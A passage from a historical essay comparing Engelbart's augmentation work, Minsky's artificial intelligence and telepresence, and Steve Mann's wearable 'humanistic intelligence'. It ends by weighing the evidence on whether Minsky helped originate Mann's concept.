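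Mann also cites both texts for the claim that Engelbart pictured a mainframe through which many people in a large amphitheatre could interact. No amphitheatre appears in either text. The architect works alone, and when several people collaborate, each has a separate workstation. Engelbart also contrasted his aim with that of the engineer Simon Ramo, whose proposals seemed to him to involve larger groups and to be less intimate and personal.

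Mann's remark that Engelbart did not foresee the significance of the personal computer is partly right. Engelbart foresaw that individuals would use computers personally, but not that each would own one. His list of radical innovations included "the digital computer as a tool for the personal use of an individual", though he expected many users to share one machine, because most requests would take it only a few thousandths of a second. Cost was also a good reason to share, since he put the price of a display at $20,000 to $60,000 and of fast memory at 60 cents to $1.50 per character.

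Both texts also contain a thought experiment that comes close to Mann's idea. Engelbart imagined that an earlier generation had invented a look-up device, cheap enough for almost everyone and light enough to carry on the person, that could display a definition in less than three seconds. He asked how vocabulary, schools and organisations would have changed. He did not plan to build the device, and it could only look things up, but he had considered how a portable aid might affect thought.

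### Long practice and constant redesign

Engelbart and Mann both accept tools that are hard to learn. Much of the 1962 report is a fictional demonstration by a trained user named Joe, who types on two chorded keysets, one for each hand. He can press several keys in a single stroke, which gives each hand more than a thousand signals. Some signals stand for whole words, and about 150 common words make up half of ordinary text. Joe claims 180 words a minute, a speed Engelbart projected but did not measure. When critics object that users should not have to program, Joe replies that people with a home workshop have to know how to change a drill size.

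Mann also accepts that users may need years of practice, and he thinks users learning from the device matters more than the device learning from them. Joe's keysets are fixed on either side of a display, whereas Mann's users should be able to type while moving around.

Mann and Engelbart differ on how much the tools should change. Mann wants a constant interface, so that practice accumulates. Engelbart wanted researchers to use each improvement immediately to build the next. He recommended that groups of four to six people develop tools for their own programming and rebuild their working methods from the bottom up. A person can hardly learn to use basic tools as automatically as a hand if they change every few months, but may miss a better interface by keeping the same one for years.

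Engelbart's approach includes a test. He chose programming partly because it is easy to check whether a program works, and he advised a more scientific approach if no gains were obvious after a year or so. The test is weak because the people who build the tools also judge them. Mann's definition includes no comparable test of whether the wearer has become more capable.

### Society's problems and the wearer's independence

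The H in H-LAM/T is a single human being, but Engelbart's reason for augmenting that person was social, while Mann starts from what wearers want for themselves. Engelbart thought the complexity of human problems was growing faster than population or output, and that the ability to solve them might be society's most important resource.

Engelbart also expected augmentation to affect groups more than individuals. In Joe's laboratory, colleagues work on the same material from their own stations and attach objections to the passages they dispute. Specialists can replace one another's terms with their own definitions. Joe estimates that three people working this way are perhaps ten times as effective as three without computers, but this figure is fictional too.

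Mann's idea also has a collective side. One of his six signal paths connects the wearer's computer to other people, and his distress detector is useful only if friends respond. In 2001 Mann described a "family-area network" that would give relatives more access to the wearer's information than the public has. He also presented a conversation system by Kaoru Sumi and Toyoaki Nishida as evidence that humanistic intelligence can be a medium between people. Each wearer in Mann's network decides what to share, whereas Engelbart's team members have free access to their common working material from the start.

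This difference becomes serious when the computer records how people work. Engelbart imagined a program that monitors Joe's use of the machine, interrupts him with questions and evaluates his methods. Joe spends about five minutes of every hour on the results. Another program identifies which of a person's steps contributed most to an argument, and team members like having an objective way to score one another. Engelbart treated this as helpful feedback. By Mann's standards, it matters who keeps the scores and whether the worker can refuse. If a manager kept the scores, the tool would become surveillance from above, which Mann's sousveillance is meant to counter.

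### Symbols on a screen and altered perception

Engelbart's computer changes how a person handles symbols, while Mann's can also change how a person perceives their surroundings. Engelbart noted that the outside world acts on both the person and the artifact, but he set this aside to concentrate on what happens between them. The Bush passage he reprinted speculates about tapping the signals in the optic nerve, but Engelbart's comments on it are about files and links.

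In Mann's EyeTap, a camera measures the light that would have entered the eye, and an "aremac" ("camera" spelled backwards) produces new light in its place. In one design, a sensor estimates the distance at which the eye is focused and sets the camera and aremac to match. Mann compares the EyeTap to a hearing aid and suggests it for people with impaired vision.

Later research on augmentation has moved in this direction. Villa and El Ali (2026), in *15 Years of Augmented Human(s) Research*, trace the field back to Licklider and Engelbart and describe a shift from designing interfaces to integrating technology with the body. They found that touch, wearable sensing, and vision and eye tracking were among the main topics in the papers of one conference series. These topics are closer to Mann's interests than to Engelbart's. However, a conference on augmented humans attracts such work, and the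 pattern is not evidence of Mann's influence.

Engelbart's system can also alter what its user sees. It can show only the statements that bear on one consideration, or replace an author's terms with the reader's own. Engelbart thought users need not care what the computer stored, as long as the display was consistent with how they understood their information. The user can still call up an article in its original form. When a wearer's glasses replace a billboard, however, there is no stored original to consult, so the wearer has to switch off the effect or look around the glasses to see what was there. Mann therefore has more reason than Engelbart to insist that users can see what the machine is doing.

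## Minsky's artificial intelligence at MIT and his part in humanistic intelligence

Licklider and Engelbart designed computers to help people think, while Marvin Minsky wanted to explain thinking well enough to build a machine that could do it. In 1968 he defined artificial intelligence as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition concerns only what the machine does, so a program that proves a theorem qualifies even if it works quite unlike a mathematician and has no user.

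Minsky nevertheless co-authored, with Mann, a 2013 paper that defines humanistic intelligence, and Mann has since said that he and Minsky developed the idea together.

### Search, planning and a society of agents

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) divides the subject into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. A computer can look for an answer that its programmer doesn't know by trying possibilities, but there are usually far too many to try. Minsky estimated that exploring checkers completely would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices, and chess about 10¹²⁰. The other four areas were largely ways to reduce the search. A program that recognises the type of problem can pick a suitable method, and one that learns can reuse what worked before. A program can also use induction to build a general model of its surroundings.

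Planning can reduce the search even more. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers ten choices, which makes 10²⁰ possible sequences. If the program first finds four intermediate results that split the proof into five stretches of four steps, it has only 5 × 10⁴, or 50,000, sequences to try. Minsky called such intermediate results "islands" and thought they were worth an enormous effort to find.

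Minsky's work on learning led him to what he called the credit-assignment problem. A program that wins at checkers has made many decisions, but there is only one result to judge them by, so it is hard to work out which ones deserve credit. Minsky needed a method that would work without an operator, whereas the operator of Mann's camcorder hardly faces this problem because the viewfinder immediately shows the effect of each adjustment.

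In the 1961 paper, Minsky expected time-shared computers to bring people and programs together, and he thought that such combinations might for a time lead the advance towards artificial intelligence. This resembles Licklider's interim stage, except that Minsky valued the partnership mainly as a route to intelligent machines. He also doubted that "intelligence" named any one thing, and thought the word meant little more than performances that people respect but do not understand.

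Minsky and John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", started their project at MIT in 1959. It joined Project MAC, which Licklider's office funded, and became a separate Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1970.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, called agents, none of which has a mind itself. His best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder switches on others that choose a place, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on agents that find a block, grasp it and put it down. Builder seems from outside to know how to make towers, but inside there are only simple agents switching one another on and off. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) opens with a similar picture of the brain as thousands of specialised subsystems that evolved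 over hundreds of millions of years.

If a single person is already a society of parts, a person and a computer could plausibly form a larger one. Minsky's theory therefore supports Mann's claim that intelligence can belong to a combination, but not his claim that the wearer should be in charge. Minsky's society has no central self directing the rest, whereas Mann needs a person to make the final decision.

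Minsky's *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) went further than either Licklider or Engelbart. Minsky answered the title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children," and argued that people would eventually replace worn-out parts of their brains and then improve on them. To show that the task was finite, he used an estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that people store about two bits of information per second. Someone who learned at that rate for 12 hours a day over 100 years would accumulate about three billion bits, which would fit on a compact disc. The estimate covers only what a person learns, not the machinery that uses it.

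### Engelbart's question and Minsky's telepresence

In a popular story, Minsky tells Engelbart that he will make machines intelligent and even conscious, and Engelbart asks what he is going to do for the people. The earliest traceable source is Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control* (1994), which places the meeting at MIT in the 1950s and says only that the two men are reputed to have had this exchange. Kelly wrote more than thirty years later and named no witness. Minsky joined the MIT faculty in 1958, so the meeting would probably have been at the very end of the decade. The story sums up a real difference in the two men's aims, but it is weak evidence that the conversation took place.

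It also leaves out Minsky's essay *Telepresence*, published in the magazine *Omni* in June 1980, which proposed a machine that was useless without a person in the loop. The operator puts on a jacket lined with sensors and small motors. Mechanical hands in another place copy each movement of the operator's arms and fingers, and sensors on the hands send sight and touch back to the operator. The jacket turns heat or pain into a signal that does not harm the operator. Minsky wanted people to work this way in mines, under the sea, in space and inside damaged nuclear plants. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had happened the year before.

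Telepresence is the closest of Minsky's proposals to Mann's. The operator wears a jacket, acts through it and feels the result, so signals run in both directions between person and machine. Minsky thought the sense of "being there" would be the hardest part to achieve, and Mann similarly wanted a machine that feels like part of the body. But the jacket is for working somewhere else, and it cuts its wearer off from their surroundings, while Mann's wearer is supposed to walk through theirs. The mechanical hands also do not need any intelligence of their own, so in Licklider's terms telepresence is an extension of the person and not a symbiosis.

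Distance also delays feedback. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth would wait at least 2.6 seconds to feel the result of a movement. In the interview *Oral History of Steve Mann* (Spicer, 2017), Mann repeated his slogan "feedback delayed is feedback denied". He gave the example of a computer with three video outputs and a television with four inputs, which can be connected in 12 ways. Because the screen takes so long to respond, a user may try the right connection and unplug it too early. An operator who knows about a fixed delay can learn to move and wait, as people do with distant machines, but the hands will no longer feel like the operator's own.

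In 1997 Mann described *My Manager*, a performance in which a distant person acted through him, reversing Minsky's arrangement of an operator controlling a distant machine. According to his festival essay, Mann carried a computer in a backpack, with a display over one or both eyes and a radio link to a remote "manager". Other people could not tell whether his words were his own. In a later version, he could let the remote person control his body. His purpose was political, because a shop assistant can blame a decision on an unseen manager and Mann wanted customers to be able to do the same.

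### Mann at the Media Lab

Mann took his doctorate in media arts and sciences at the MIT Media Lab, which opened in 1985. He did not belong to Minsky's AI Laboratory, which was separate. His supervisor was Rosalind Picard, who is known for her work on computers that recognise emotion.

Sources differ on when Mann was at MIT. He told Spicer that he was there in "like 1992 to 1996", but added that this was a little off because he had spent some time at HP Labs in California. Jones (2025), in *The Accidental Engineer Who Conjured Up Extended Reality*, dates his master's from McMaster University to 1991 and says he invented extended reality at MIT with Charles Wyckoff that same year. Other accounts date the master's to 1992. Jones and the university agree that he received his doctorate in 1997, the year on the thesis. Mann therefore arrived in 1991 or 1992 and finished in 1997, even if he spent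 less time on campus towards the end.

Mann says he applied only to MIT, with a portfolio based on a wave-displaying machine he had built at the age of 12. There he started a wearable computing project and was its first member. No existing wireless service met his needs, so he put an antenna on the Media Lab's roof and later on the Green Building, the tallest in the city. A microwave link and a cable carried the signal back to equipment in his office. He also applied for a band of radio frequencies for what he called a "community of cyborgs".

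Minsky was also at the Media Lab, as a founding member and, during the 1990s, as Toshiba Professor of Media Arts and Sciences. In his obituary *Marvin Minsky*, the novelist David Brin remembers a man who started collaborations across every field and was approachable even by shy students. Mann could easily have talked to him. Mann's thesis cites Minsky, which is evidence that Mann used his work but not that they collaborated. The clearest dated contact between the two came in 2013, sixteen years after Mann graduated.

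### Becoming intelligent or building intelligence

Mann first presented humanistic intelligence by contrasting it with Minsky's field. In his 1997 forum post, preserved by Ars Electronica, he described the goal of artificial intelligence as producing machines with human-level intelligence, and the goal of humanistic intelligence as producing a combined entity of human and machine. In the festival essay, the aim of humanistic intelligence is to "become" intelligent with the help of prostheses, instead of being "replaced or disenfranchised by intelligent machines".

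This is a fair description of Minsky's long-term hopes but not of all his work. Much of the 1961 paper is about getting programs to solve particular problems, and a program that plays checkers doesn't disenfranchise anyone. Minsky's 1994 essay also blurs the choice between becoming and being replaced. A person who replaced their brain piece by piece would be becoming intelligent through prostheses, in Mann's phrase, and might end up as one of Minsky's robots. Mann would ask whether the person stays in control, able to see what each new part is doing and override it, while Minsky was more interested in what such a mind could achieve.

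A deeper difference appears in the forum post, where Mann writes that another person, rather than the machine, can help the wearer over the radio. In his original photographic system, someone at the other end typically sent the wearer information. He compared this with the psychologist Stanley Milgram's "cyranoid", a person who speaks only the words of an unseen person, though anyone talking to Mann's wearer would hear a mixture of the wearer's opinions and those of the remote helpers. Under Minsky's definition, this help would not count as artificial intelligence because a person is doing the thinking, but for Mann the arrangement can still count as humanistic intelligence.

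The contrast was never complete, though, because Mann says in the same post that the second brain "can and should have its own 'intelligence'", provided it does not take away the wearer's ability to control and observe it. He therefore had no objection to Minsky's kind of machine as a component, only to a machine that leaves its user out.

Mann's own eyewear shows how hard that condition can be to apply. He told Spicer about a vision system that used infrared light and could be blinded by surveillance cameras in restaurants and similar places, which also used infrared. He had the system learn to boost its output whenever this happened, and it worked so well that his arrival turned the surveillance monitors white. Mann had chosen the goal of seeing properly, and the machine had found its own way to reach it. Through the glasses he could observe what the machine did for him, but not its effect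 on the other cameras.

In 1997 humanistic intelligence was an alternative to AI, but in Mann's later texts the opposition almost disappears. Mann introduced his Linux project as a framework for "machine intelligence" that arises from human intelligence in the feedback loop. In 2018 Mann and colleagues described humanistic intelligence as human-in-the-loop AI. In *Sousveillant Cities and Media*, Mann, Havens and colleagues call it "machine learning done right", which makes it a standard for good AI. They illustrate it with a bicycle and a car. A bicycle responds directly to the pedals and brakes, and the rider feels at once how it responds to the road. A modern car may detect that its driver is tired and may report their driving to an insurer, but it reveals little about itself.

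### The Society of Intelligent Veillance

*The Society of Intelligent Veillance*, by Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Mann, is a five-page paper in the proceedings of a 2013 conference on technology and society. Kurzweil is an inventor and writer best known for predicting that human and machine intelligence will merge. Mann was general chair of the conference, which opened in Toronto on June 27, and IEEE Technology and Society Magazine's *Call for Delegates and Patrons* (2013) lists all three men as keynote speakers. The call includes the question of what happens in a world of smart lights and smart toilets "when you have 'smart people'". Mann had drawn the same contrast between smart things and smart people in 1997. According to Bookman (2013), some attendees were most interested in Mann's eyewear and the forthcoming Google Glass, and others in the ethics.

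The title combines Minsky's *The Society of Mind* with "veillance", Mann's general word for watching. Mann explained to Spicer that "sur" means "over", so surveillance implies that someone powerful is looking down, and that removing the prefix leaves a neutral term for sensing. His later papers connect these two ideas. AI increasingly does the watching that people used to do, so *Sousveillant Cities and Media* asks whether people have the right to record and understand machines as well as police officers. It treats that question as central to what the three men call humanistic intelligence. In his 2016 paper, Mann says that this intelligence "harnesses beneficial veillance", as when a machine senses a person to turn on a light.

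The 2016 paper also quotes the 2013 definition. The first of its two sentences is, apart from a few small words, the definition Mann published alone in 2001. The second is a prediction that when a wearable computer embodies humanistic intelligence and its own intelligence matches the biological brain, "something much more powerful emerges", resulting in superhuman intelligence in a single "cyborg" being.

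In the 2013 prediction, humanistic intelligence reaches its highest form only when the wearable has human-level intelligence, which in 1997 was the goal of a separate field, artificial intelligence. Minsky's programme would therefore have to succeed before Mann's loop could join the finished machine to a person.

Whether the pair would be superhuman also depends on how often they make the same mistakes and whether the wearer can tell which of them is right. Suppose a person and a wearable each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They are both right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent, and they disagree on the remaining 32 per cent. A wearer who always knew which of them to believe would score 96 per cent, but one who had to guess would still score 80. If the two tended to make the same mistakes, even perfect judgment would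 add little. The studies of doctors and patients discussed earlier suggest that people often fail to get the full benefit of a capable machine.

A defender could answer that a closely connected pair does more than choose between two answers, because the machine can supply something the wearer would never have perceived. Mann's radar clothing already did this in 1997, with a computer far below the level of a brain. Some superhuman abilities therefore arrive long before the machine reaches the threshold in the definition, and reaching it does not automatically bring general superhuman intelligence.

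The definition also doesn't cover what happens if the machine keeps improving. The person would then become the weaker half of the "cyborg" and might contribute little besides goals. Minsky accepts successors of that kind in his 1994 essay, whereas Mann, in his earlier work, accepts them only if the wearer remains in control. The two sentences from 2013 do not mention control.

The definition does not show who wrote which part, but the prediction resembles Kurzweil's earlier work more than Mann's. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, had already described a merger of human and machine intelligence that would "create something bigger than itself". Minsky's contribution is easiest to see in the title and in the idea that a mind can be made of parts. In an interview in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, Kurzweil recalls meeting Minsky in 1962, at age 14, and says that Minsky remained his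 mentor for 54 years.

### Did Minsky help create humanistic intelligence?

Mann gave Minsky a much larger part in his 2017 interview with Spicer. He said that "him and I together developed" the framework and that the 2013 paper "introduced the concept". *Mann, Steve*, a University of Toronto staff biography, states that Mann created the "new discipline" of humanistic intelligence with Minsky and Kurzweil. Another University of Toronto profile, *Steve Mann*, contains an identical sentence, so the two pages are one piece of evidence.

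The paper cannot have introduced the concept, because Mann had named and described it in print sixteen years earlier. His 1997 festival essay refers to it as a foundation "that I call 'Humanistic Intelligence'". Mann was the sole author of that essay, of his thesis, and of the 1998 conference talk in which he presented his camera as an example of the concept. Even the 2016 paper, which credits the definition to all three men, labels its diagram of the feedback loop "S. Mann, 1998".

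A weaker version of the claim is harder to rule out, because Mann and Minsky worked in the same laboratory for about five years, and conversations there could have shaped the idea without leaving a record. But Mann's 1997 texts contrast the idea with artificial intelligence, which would be odd if he had developed it with one of that field's founders. The claim also conflicts with Mann's 2001 account, which dates the framework to before he went to MIT. Later in the 2017 interview, he described humanistic intelligence as something "I've come up with".

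The university's wording might mean that the three men established a field of study, not that they originated the idea. The 2013 paper gives some support to this reading, but one short paper is limited evidence of a field. The evidence that can be dated indicates that Mann formulated humanistic intelligence alone in the 1990s, and that Minsky and Kurzweil joined him in restating and expanding it in 2013. By then Minsky had put his name to a definition of intelligence that, unlike his own of 1968, required a human in the loop.
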